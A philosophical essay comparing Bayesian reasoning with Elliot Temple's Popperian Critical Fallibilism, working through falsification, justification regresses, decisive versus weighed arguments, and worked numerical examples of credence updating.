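Deutsch refutes the idea that science simply seeks high credence, since "It will rain tomorrow or it won't" has a probability of 1 and no scientific interest. But his argument doesn't rule out having credences in theories. A gambler cares about the size of a prize, which isn't a probability, and still considers the odds of winning it. Similarly, a Bayesian can value theories for what they explain and still have credences in them. In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*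 (2016), Deutsch goes further and proposes a theory of testing, based on Popper's, that doesn't use credences.

### Black swans and the regress

Bayesians often reply to Popper that falsification is a limiting case of updating. If a theory gives an observation zero probability and the observation occurs, Bayes' theorem reduces the theory's probability to zero. Real observations are less decisive. As a commenter under *Bayesianism versus Critical Rationalism* pointed out, an apparent black swan may be a painted white one, or a goose.

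Suppose a birdwatcher is 90% confident that all swans are white. The probability of a black swan report is 0.1% if that is true, since someone could see a painted swan or mistake a goose for a swan, and 5% if it is false. One report lowers the birdwatcher's confidence to about 15%, and a second independent report lowers it to about 0.4%. The post *I mean, Bayes and Popper, they’re not like night and day, right?* lists as one difference between the two views that Popperian refutation is all or nothing, while Bayesian negative evidence is gradual.

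Temple rightly objected that Yudkowsky had attributed to Popper the view that theories can be "definitely falsified", since Popper thought refutations were fallible too. But the birdwatcher's numbers also measure how much doubt remains after one report, and Popper's theory offers no comparable measure.

A Popperian in the thread asked where such numbers come from, and how you would work out the probability that you had gone temporarily insane and imagined the swan, and then the probability that you were right about that. The Popperian tried to calculate these, starting with a 0.00001% chance of insanity and a 50% chance that this figure was substantially wrong, and soon gave up. The opponent answered that doubts about doubts alternate in sign and get smaller, so the series converges. The Popperian replied that infinitely many probabilities below 1 multiply to practically zero.

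Neither got the mathematics right. Learning that an estimate is wrong doesn't reveal whether it was too high or too low, so the signs need not alternate. But the infinite product 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … never falls below 1/2, and such a product would in any case give the chance that every claim in the chain is correct, not the chance of insanity. Bayesians usually take an average. If the figure of 0.00001% has a 50% chance of being a hundred times too low, and is otherwise right, the credence becomes about 0.0005%, which is fifty times higher but still tiny.

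The calculation can therefore stop, but someone still has to supply the weights without proof. Temple aims his own version of the regress at this lack of proof. Anyone who claims that an idea is true, or offers even a 1% guarantee that it is, must say what guarantees the claim. The answer is another claim, which needs its own guarantee, and so on without end. In *Popperian Decision making* (2011), Temple concluded that all justificationist epistemologies are false, and he counted arbitrary foundations and circular arguments as failures too.

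This argument works against guarantees, including those with a percentage attached. It doesn't work against credences as such, because a person can be 70% confident without claiming that anything guarantees the figure. Subjective Bayesians, who allow any prior that obeys the rules of probability, lose little by admitting that nothing does. Objective Bayesians, who think that rationality narrows down the choice of prior, do need to explain to Temple what makes one prior right. A commenter under *Bayesianism versus Critical Rationalism* described many LessWrong users as objective Bayesians.

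### Whether Critical Rationalism escapes the circle

Temple's critics replied that Critical Rationalism has the same problem. One critic, writing under *Bayesian Epistemology vs Popper*, asked how a Popperian knows which forms of criticism are valid, since justifying or criticising them appears to start another regress. Popperians answer that the regress arises only for people who demand justification. Popperians guess at standards of criticism, use them, and change them when someone finds a fault.

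That removes the demand for a proof, but a Bayesian can treat a prior the same way. In *reply to benelliott about Popper issues* (2011), Temple responds to benelliott, who had suggested that he arrived at Bayesianism through something like this self-correction. If so, Popper's method can't rule out Bayes in advance.

Fallibilist argued in 2017 that induction can't be used to evaluate induction, whereas Critical Rationalism can be used to improve or even refute Critical Rationalism. entirelyuseless replied that induction could also be used to refute itself. If every regularity people had relied on had later broken down, we could infer by induction that the next one would too. And if it makes no sense to trust a refuted method when evaluating that same method, this applies equally to Critical Rationalism. entirelyuseless had the stronger argument, because showing that a method undermines itself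 is an ordinary way to argue against it and can be used against either theory.

### The open letter to MIRI

If Temple is right about induction, researchers who model an ideal mind as a Bayesian reasoner are studying something that can't create knowledge. He raised the dispute with MIRI in an open letter in November 2017. The LessWrong link to the letter scored −12 and drew 162 comments. In the highest-scoring comment, jimrandomh interpreted the letter as a public demand that a small group of people read ten thousand words of Temple's writing and then discuss the philosophy of induction in depth. Temple asked how they would stop being wrong if he, Popper and Deutsch were right. ChristianKl answered that thousands of philosophers could ask the same thing.

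JenniferRM came closest to discussing MIRI's research. She suggested that methods of inference work because of a "lucky fit" with the limited kinds of problem they meet, since attempts to explain good thinking for all possible inputs tend to end in impossibility proofs. She thought MIRI's Garrabrant inductor was relevant. It addresses a gap in Bayesian theory, which treats an ideal reasoner as already certain of every mathematical theorem and so can't describe a mathematician who is unsure whether a conjecture is true. The inductor treats credences as market prices and adjusts them so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits at limited risk. MIRI was therefore already working on this gap, though the inductor doesn't explain how anyone thinks of a new conjecture.

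### Machines that produce new ideas

Fallibilist, whom Temple said he couldn't identify, made much broader claims about AI in the same thread, arguing that people are already universal creators of knowledge, so no machine could be on a higher level. Fallibilist also claimed that an AI would have to learn by guessing and criticism, as children do, and that the breakthrough would come from epistemology. Even if this is all true, a machine might still think far faster than people. In *Questions about AGI's Importance*, a commenter argued that AI can go from doing a task at all to beating every human at it within a few years, citing chess and Go. Both are poor examples, because programs played each game for decades before one beat the best human players.

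*The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, also by an associate of Temple's, states the claim about universality in a form that can be checked against evidence. It argues that anything that can create some knowledge can create any knowledge, so AI will arrive in one jump and not through systems that solve a gradually widening range of problems. Another associate, in *Interesting Article*, thought AI was a long way off and complained that researchers were pursuing inductivist approaches.

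Temple himself discussed language models on the Critical Fallibilism forum in April 2026. The index of that thread, *AGI, LLMs, CR and CF* (2026), lists 21 posts by him over four days but gives only their titles and times, so it doesn't show whether he shares his associates' views.

Masley disputes the common claim that language models cannot create knowledge, arguing in *AI can obviously create new knowledge* that knowledge is justified true belief and that even a Google search can produce a new belief of this kind. This argument won't persuade Temple, who rejects that definition. A better test would be a case in which a language model supplied the main ideas for an algorithm that researchers had wanted for decades, and people only verified and simplified it.

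Such an algorithm would be new knowledge under Temple's definition of knowledge as information adapted to a purpose. Almost all possible algorithms are useless for any given problem, so the model would have done most of the selecting before anyone saw its output. This weakens a possible Popperian reply, that the model produced the guesses and the people criticised them.

If a model tried to invent a new way of training AI and did worse than human researchers, that would not refute the all-or-nothing view, because people with a universal capacity for knowledge also fail at hard problems. A success would be harder to reconcile with the view. If a language model can create some knowledge, then either it can create any knowledge, and the jump came from the kind of research the associates dismissed, or the ability comes in degrees.

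Neither outcome would settle the dispute between Bayesians and Popperians. A Bayesian could explain the new algorithm by saying that training on text had given the model a good prior over mathematical ideas, and a Popperian could say that the model had tried out ideas and discarded the bad ones. Both descriptions might be true, but an engineer couldn't work out how to build the model from either.

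## Whether arguments can be weighed

Bayesian updating treats evidence as a matter of degree, and most people treat arguments the same way. They call some arguments strong and others weak, and take the side that seems stronger overall. Temple thinks this is a mistake, and his alternative is Critical Fallibilism's main addition to Popper. In the introduction to his course *Yes or No Philosophy*, which Rosenbaum transcribed in *ET's YESNO Intro video (transcript)* (2019), Temple tells people to judge ideas yes or no rather than by how much support they have. The course also includes commentaries on Popper's and Deutsch's books, because Temple thinks Popper and Deutsch sometimes make the same mistake.

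### Decisive and indecisive arguments

Temple calls an argument decisive if accepting it while denying its conclusion would be a contradiction. In Popper's example, a white raven is decisive against "all ravens are black" for anyone who accepts that they saw one, but no number of black ravens is decisive in favour of the claim.

Popper mainly distinguished negative arguments from positive ones, while Temple distinguishes decisive arguments from indecisive ones, so he also rejects many criticisms. "The kitchen is ugly" is an indecisive criticism of a house because a buyer can agree with it and buy the house anyway. "It has only three bedrooms" is decisive if the buyer needs at least four. Temple considers a pool a strong argument by ordinary standards, but still indecisive because it is compatible with either decision.

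Most decisive arguments are negative. An engineer would have to rule out every possible fault to show decisively that an aeroplane will fly safely, whereas one engine fault can cause a crash.

Temple judges an idea only for a stated purpose and in a stated context, because a house with three bedrooms can be too small for one buyer but not for another. Going to McDonald's for a burger works as a way to get lunch, but not if the lunch must be gluten-free. A price of $100 refutes the idea of buying something on a $20 budget, but not on a $200 budget.

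*Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms* suggests that people get by with indecisive arguments, despite their supposed defects, because many of these are decisive arguments stated carelessly. "I'll go to McDonald's because it's close" doesn't rule out going elsewhere, but a hungry person who will walk for at most five minutes can reject Burger King for being further away than that. Praise for one option becomes a criticism of its rivals for lacking the same merit. If they don't lack it, the praise was no reason to prefer the first option. Temple hypothesizes that any argument that can't be converted this way is wrong.

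Arguments that rely on credences can also be converted into decisive ones. For the gardener with the yellow-leaved plant, doing nothing had a higher expected cost than the treatment. If the purpose is to choose the option with the lower expected cost, this is a decisive argument against doing nothing. It has the form Temple asks for, but it relies on the gardener's credence in root rot. To exclude it, Temple needs his separate arguments against credences.

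A commenter objected that if all arguments are fallible, none are decisive. Temple answered that a decisive argument settles the issue given its premises, and that people can revise the premises later. This is a good answer. A buyer who needs four bedrooms and counts three in a house can reject it on that basis, then reconsider if the count turns out to be wrong.

The same commenter's better objection was that contradiction is symmetrical. If a report of a white raven contradicts the theory that all ravens are black, one of them is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. The commenter thought that people must weigh the report against the theory. Temple replied that weighing is only one way to choose between two ideas, but he didn't describe another in that reply. He could say that one should look for criticisms of the report, such as that the light was bad or the raven had been painted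 white. But when the critic can't check those, the choice between report and theory depends on how likely a mistake was.

Temple also says that truth is success at a purpose, so "2+2=5" is a true answer to a request for an equation that breaks the laws of arithmetic. Another commenter asked what purpose "true" has in the definition of a decisive argument, and Temple said the purpose is logical correctness. The commenter had found an oddity, since "2+2=5" is a right answer to the request only because the equation is false in the ordinary sense. But the definition of a decisive argument works with the ordinary sense of "true".

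### Adding unlike things

Temple's post on decision making for the Effective Altruism Forum gives a mathematical argument against weighing. People want "complex solutions like correctly weighting and adding 50 factors", as Temple has put it on LessWrong, and he thinks that in general no such sum exists. His example has three options with scores on three factors, where more is always better:

| Option | x | y | z | Total if all are dollars | Total if y and z are yen |
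|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 5 | $16 | $3.13 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 2 | $12 | $9.03 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 7 | $17 | $4.13 |

C wins if all the scores are in dollars, but B wins if y and z are in yen, at 100 yen to the dollar. The totals make sense in either case because dollars and yen are both money. But if x is a price, y is cuteness and z is size, the scores have no common unit, and 3 + 8 + 5 is no more meaningful than adding acres, hours and grams.

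Multiplying the scores does produce a single number, which is 120 for A, 18 for B and 168 for C. Temple objects that the units, such as acre-hour-grams, don't correspond to anything people want. Some products and ratios are useful, so he accepts cost-benefit analysis. A plan that helps 300 people for $100 helps three people per dollar, which is better than one that helps 500 people for $200.

In practice, people who add up pros and cons convert everything into points for goodness, but Temple argues that this only hides the problem of comparing different qualities. If a point of friendliness is worth four points of goodness and a point of cuteness is worth two, then a point of friendliness is worth twice as much as a point of cuteness. Someone who can't compare friendliness and cuteness directly has no better way of finding the conversion rates. Temple suspects that people adjust the weights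 until they get the answer they already believed, as when the makers of college rankings give high weights to whatever Harvard is good at.

Temple does allow exceptions, such as chess programs. They have traditionally counted a pawn as 1 point, a knight as about 3.25, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9.75, with perhaps 0.03 for each square a bishop can move to. By adding up these points and looking many moves ahead, they play better than the best humans. Temple says this works because chess is simple, with fixed rules and one clear aim. It also helps that programmers can change a weight, play thousands of games and see whether the program wins more often. They find good weights by guessing and correcting their guesses, which is how Popperians think people learn everything.

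### Pass or fail

Temple's alternative is to ask whether each factor is good enough for the purpose, score it 1 for yes and 0 for no, and multiply. Suppose that success requires at least 4 on x, 5 on y and 5 on z:

| Option | x ≥ 4 | y ≥ 5 | z ≥ 5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only C passes. A single zero makes the product zero, so no amount of cuteness can make up for a price above the budget. Temple found a similar method in a book by the management writer Eli Goldratt, who suggested listing the drawbacks of buying a boat and buying it only if one can solve them all. Temple also sees an overlap with satisficing, which means accepting a good-enough option without looking for the best.

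The arithmetic matters less than Temple suggests, since one could equally add the ones and zeros and require a total of 3. Factors of different kinds can be combined because an earlier step turns each of them into an answer to "is it good enough?"

If 3 is enough for x, A passes as well as C. Temple has several ways of choosing between survivors:

- Treat them as equally good and take either, since most goals have many solutions and further comparison often isn't worth the time.
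- Adopt a more ambitious purpose. Requiring 7 on y leaves only A, and requiring 6 on z leaves only C.
- Maximise one factor among the options that pass. C wins on x and z, and A wins on y.

The last two can favour either option, depending on which factor the chooser cares about more, and weights are supposed to express that judgement. One commenter had a related worry about choosing a restaurant. If people adjust their stated purpose until only their favourite passes, the method has not helped them choose, and if the purpose excludes their favourite, they will regret the choice. Temple asked where the preference came from, and said that people can use any method, which would include his own, to rationalise a conclusion they have already reached.

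The commenter who had raised the symmetry of contradiction called decisiveness "disguised weighting" that relies on an arbitrary threshold. Temple answered that goals have breakpoints, where a small difference in quantity separates success from failure. Some goals do, such as getting a sofa through a door. But nothing special happens to a commute at 15 minutes, and a home buyer who rejects a 16-minute one has chosen the cut-off for convenience.

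Suppose a fourth option scores 3.9 on x and 100 on both y and z. It fails under the original thresholds and C passes, although many people would give up a tenth of a point on x to gain so much on y and z. Temple lets people reconsider the goal, but here they would do so because high scores compensate for a low one. He also lets them join purposes with "or", so they could set the thresholds at either 4, 5 and 5 or 3.9, 50 and 50. With enough such clauses, a pass/fail rule can reproduce almost any set of trade-offs. Temple is therefore right that decisive reasoning can make decisions as fine-grained as anyone likes, but whoever writes the clauses has to know how much of one thing is worth how much of another.

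On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader who had only skimmed the post thought that the method would reliably lead to mediocrity, by selecting projects with no red flags and nothing amazing about them. Temple replied that people should ask whether a method works at all before asking whether it avoids mediocrity. He could have answered more directly that his method lets people maximise one factor, which could be the expected number of people helped. Suppose that one project is certain to help 300 people and another has a 10% chance of helping 10,000. The second project would fail a requirement that projects probably succeed, but it would be chosen on expected number helped, by 1,000 to 300. Calculating that number requires a probability, however, so this answer would reintroduce credences.

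### Converting everything to utility

The most common reply to Temple was that people add the value of apples to the value of oranges, not the fruits themselves, and value is a single dimension. One reader explained that a person assigns a utility, a number for how much they want an outcome, to each combination of factors. Sometimes this is a simple subtraction, such as how good an apple is minus how much it costs. With muffin ingredients it may be closer to multiplication, since flour is worth little without eggs. Temple restated this view, and the reader called the restatement excellent.

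Another reader pointed out that health economists already do this. A questionnaire called the EQ-5D asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, each on a scale from 1 (no problems) to 3 (extreme problems). Someone with moderate pain and no other problems is in state 11121. The digits are only labels, and nobody adds them up. Instead, researchers ask people to compare whole states, in one of several ways:

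- In a time trade-off, someone who judges ten years in moderate pain equal to eight years in perfect health gives the state a value of 8/10, or 0.8.
- In a standard gamble, someone chooses between a fixed time in the state and a bet that brings either the same time in perfect health or immediate death. If they are indifferent when the chance of death is 20%, the value is again 0.8.
- In a person trade-off, someone may judge that curing 500 people of the condition for a year is worth as much as giving 100 healthy people an extra year of life. The value is 1 − 100/500, which is also 0.8.

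Temple replied that all these methods rely on the respondent's judgement without explaining how the respondent makes it. They turn existing knowledge into numbers, while he wants to know how people get that knowledge. He made the same point on LessWrong, asking why someone who makes up numbers until they feel right doesn't just make up the conclusion.

This is reasonable as a complaint about epistemology. A survey can show that people would give up two years in ten to avoid pain, but not whether they are right to. Still, the figure of 0.8 has a definite meaning, and a hospital can use it to compare a treatment for pain with one that prolongs life. Separate numbers also have an advantage over a made-up conclusion, because another person can dispute one of them and see whether the result changes. Temple's method needs judgement too, because somebody has to decide how many bedrooms are enough,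 and multiplying provides no way to decide this.

Temple's more moderate claim is that conversions are approximate and work only in particular circumstances. A person may trade an hour for $20 at work, but not 24 times a day, and someone who already has plenty of a thing gains less from more of it. This is an objection to fixed weights but not to assigning a utility to each whole outcome, since the utility of the fifteenth hour of work can differ from that of the first. The LessWrong commenter was right to tell Temple that being problematic "is far short of" being impossible.

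### Why act on the idea that survives

Both methods end with a choice, and the person choosing has to expect it to turn out well. Salmon asked why anyone should act on a theory that has merely not failed yet, and his question therefore applies to Temple as well as to Popper. LSE's *Revising Induction*, a lecture for philosophy students, treats this question as the most serious difficulty for Popper's view.

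*Rational Prediction* (Salmon 1981) separates predictions that test a theory from predictions that people act on. A scientist can learn a great deal from a test prediction that turns out false, but a passenger who predicts that the plane will stay up needs to be right. Popper held that a theory's corroboration, its record under testing, is only a report on its past performance, and also that it is rational to act on the best-tested theory. Salmon couldn't see how a record that has no implications for the future could be a reason to prefer one prediction to another.

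John Watkins, defending Popper, said that if two hypotheses are otherwise equal, a person should choose the better-corroborated one because there is nothing else to go on. Salmon answered that they could flip a coin or choose the hypothesis with fewer letters. Watkins must have meant that there is no other rational basis, but whether corroboration is a rational basis was the point in dispute. Popper said he knew of nothing more rational than critical discussion. Salmon replied that if no method of prediction has any rational basis, one could also say that nothing is more rational than consulting Chinese fortune cookies.

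As with the letter game, Temple's answer is to prefer ideas with no known error. Alan Forrester, who recommends Temple's work, applied this idea in the comments under Conjectures and Refutations' *Salmon on rational prediction* (2020). A reader had asked him about a woman who can reach the ground floor by taking the lift or by jumping out of the window. If the past is no guide to the future, the reader thought, she might as well flip a coin. Forrester replied that an unrefuted theory implies the jump may hurt her. The idea that it won't hurt her contradicts that theory, so it is refuted.

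This works only if she has already accepted the usual theory. The theory that falls injure people until noon today and are harmless afterwards also fits every past observation, and the two theories contradict each other equally. Forrester had dealt with such rivals ten years earlier, in the comments under Critical Rationalism's *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010), by requiring that a theory also be a good explanation. That requirement rules out the noon theory, as it did the switch to b.

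As with the letters, the woman learns from this which theory to use but gets no reason to expect it to predict better. As Peter D Jones argued in the same comments, a Popperian can't say that well-tested theories have been reliable so far, because that would be induction. Salmon's objection stands, although he didn't offer a justification of induction either.

Some Popperians accept the consequence. In *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, Frederick (2020) argues that Popper slipped into induction when he told people to act on the best-tested theory. Scientists act against such theories whenever they try to refute them, and Galileo built a telescope although the best optical theory of the time ruled it out. Frederick concludes that people can rationally act on the best-tested theory or against it. This position is consistent, but it leaves the woman free to choose the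 window. Frederick says only that there are other ways to test the law of falling bodies.

Temple's rule about purposes improves on this. A physicist who wants to test a theory and a woman who wants to get downstairs unhurt have different purposes, so the same action can be right for one and wrong for the other. Forrester adds that people should monitor whether a solution is working and correct it if it isn't. This is good advice for designing a plane, because a black box can record what went wrong, but the woman can't correct a decision to leave by the window once she has acted on it.

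### Several pieces of evidence

Temple says his objection to adding unlike factors also applies to updating credences on several pieces of evidence. If so, it would mathematically refute ordinary Bayesian practice. Neither his post nor the replies quoted here give a worked example of such an update, but one is easy to construct.

Suppose the gardener finds that the plant's roots smell bad, which is four times as probable with root rot as without it. The plant is also growing new leaves, which is half as probable with root rot as without it. These factors, 4 and 1/2, are likelihood ratios. If the two signs are independent both when there is root rot and when there isn't, the gardener can multiply the ratios to get 2. A prior of 0.2 for root rot means odds of 1 to 4, so the new odds are 2 to 4 and the gardener's credence in root rot rises to 1/3.

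The objection about units doesn't apply to Bayesian updating, because a likelihood ratio is one probability divided by another and has no units. This is true even though a smell and a growing leaf are as different as cuteness and price. Measuring the leaves in inches instead of centimetres leaves the ratio unchanged, and Temple's own post allows people to multiply or add plain numbers freely. The gardener can even do this sum by addition, counting how many times the odds double. A ratio of 4 doubles them twice and a ratio of 1/2 halves them once, so the net effect is one doubling.

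Other objections do apply to weighing arguments this way. The gardener needs a source for the ratios of 4 and 1/2. Plant records might supply them, but there are no records of how often a result would occur if general relativity were false. The signs may also depend on each other. If the smell and soggy soil both come from a leaking pot, multiplying their ratios counts the leak twice.

Where the ratios are available, the gardener can use them to combine the strengths of several signs, which pass/fail judgements of each sign don't allow. Three independent signs with a ratio of 3 each would raise the gardener's credence from 0.2 to 0.87, although none of them is decisive alone. Temple's definition allows a group of arguments to be decisive together. But to know when a group of weak signs is large enough to act on, the gardener has to combine their strengths.

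The same calculation applies to the ravens. If 1% of ravens were white, the probability that a thousand ravens chosen at random would all be black is about 1 in 23,000. A thousand black ravens therefore favour "all ravens are black" over that rival by about 23,000 to 1. They favour it by only about 1.000001 to 1 over the rival that one raven in a billion is white. Temple is right that no number of black ravens excludes a white one, but he is wrong that indecisive arguments "don't do anything". The thousand ravens are strong evidence against the first rival, even though they are almost no evidence against the second.
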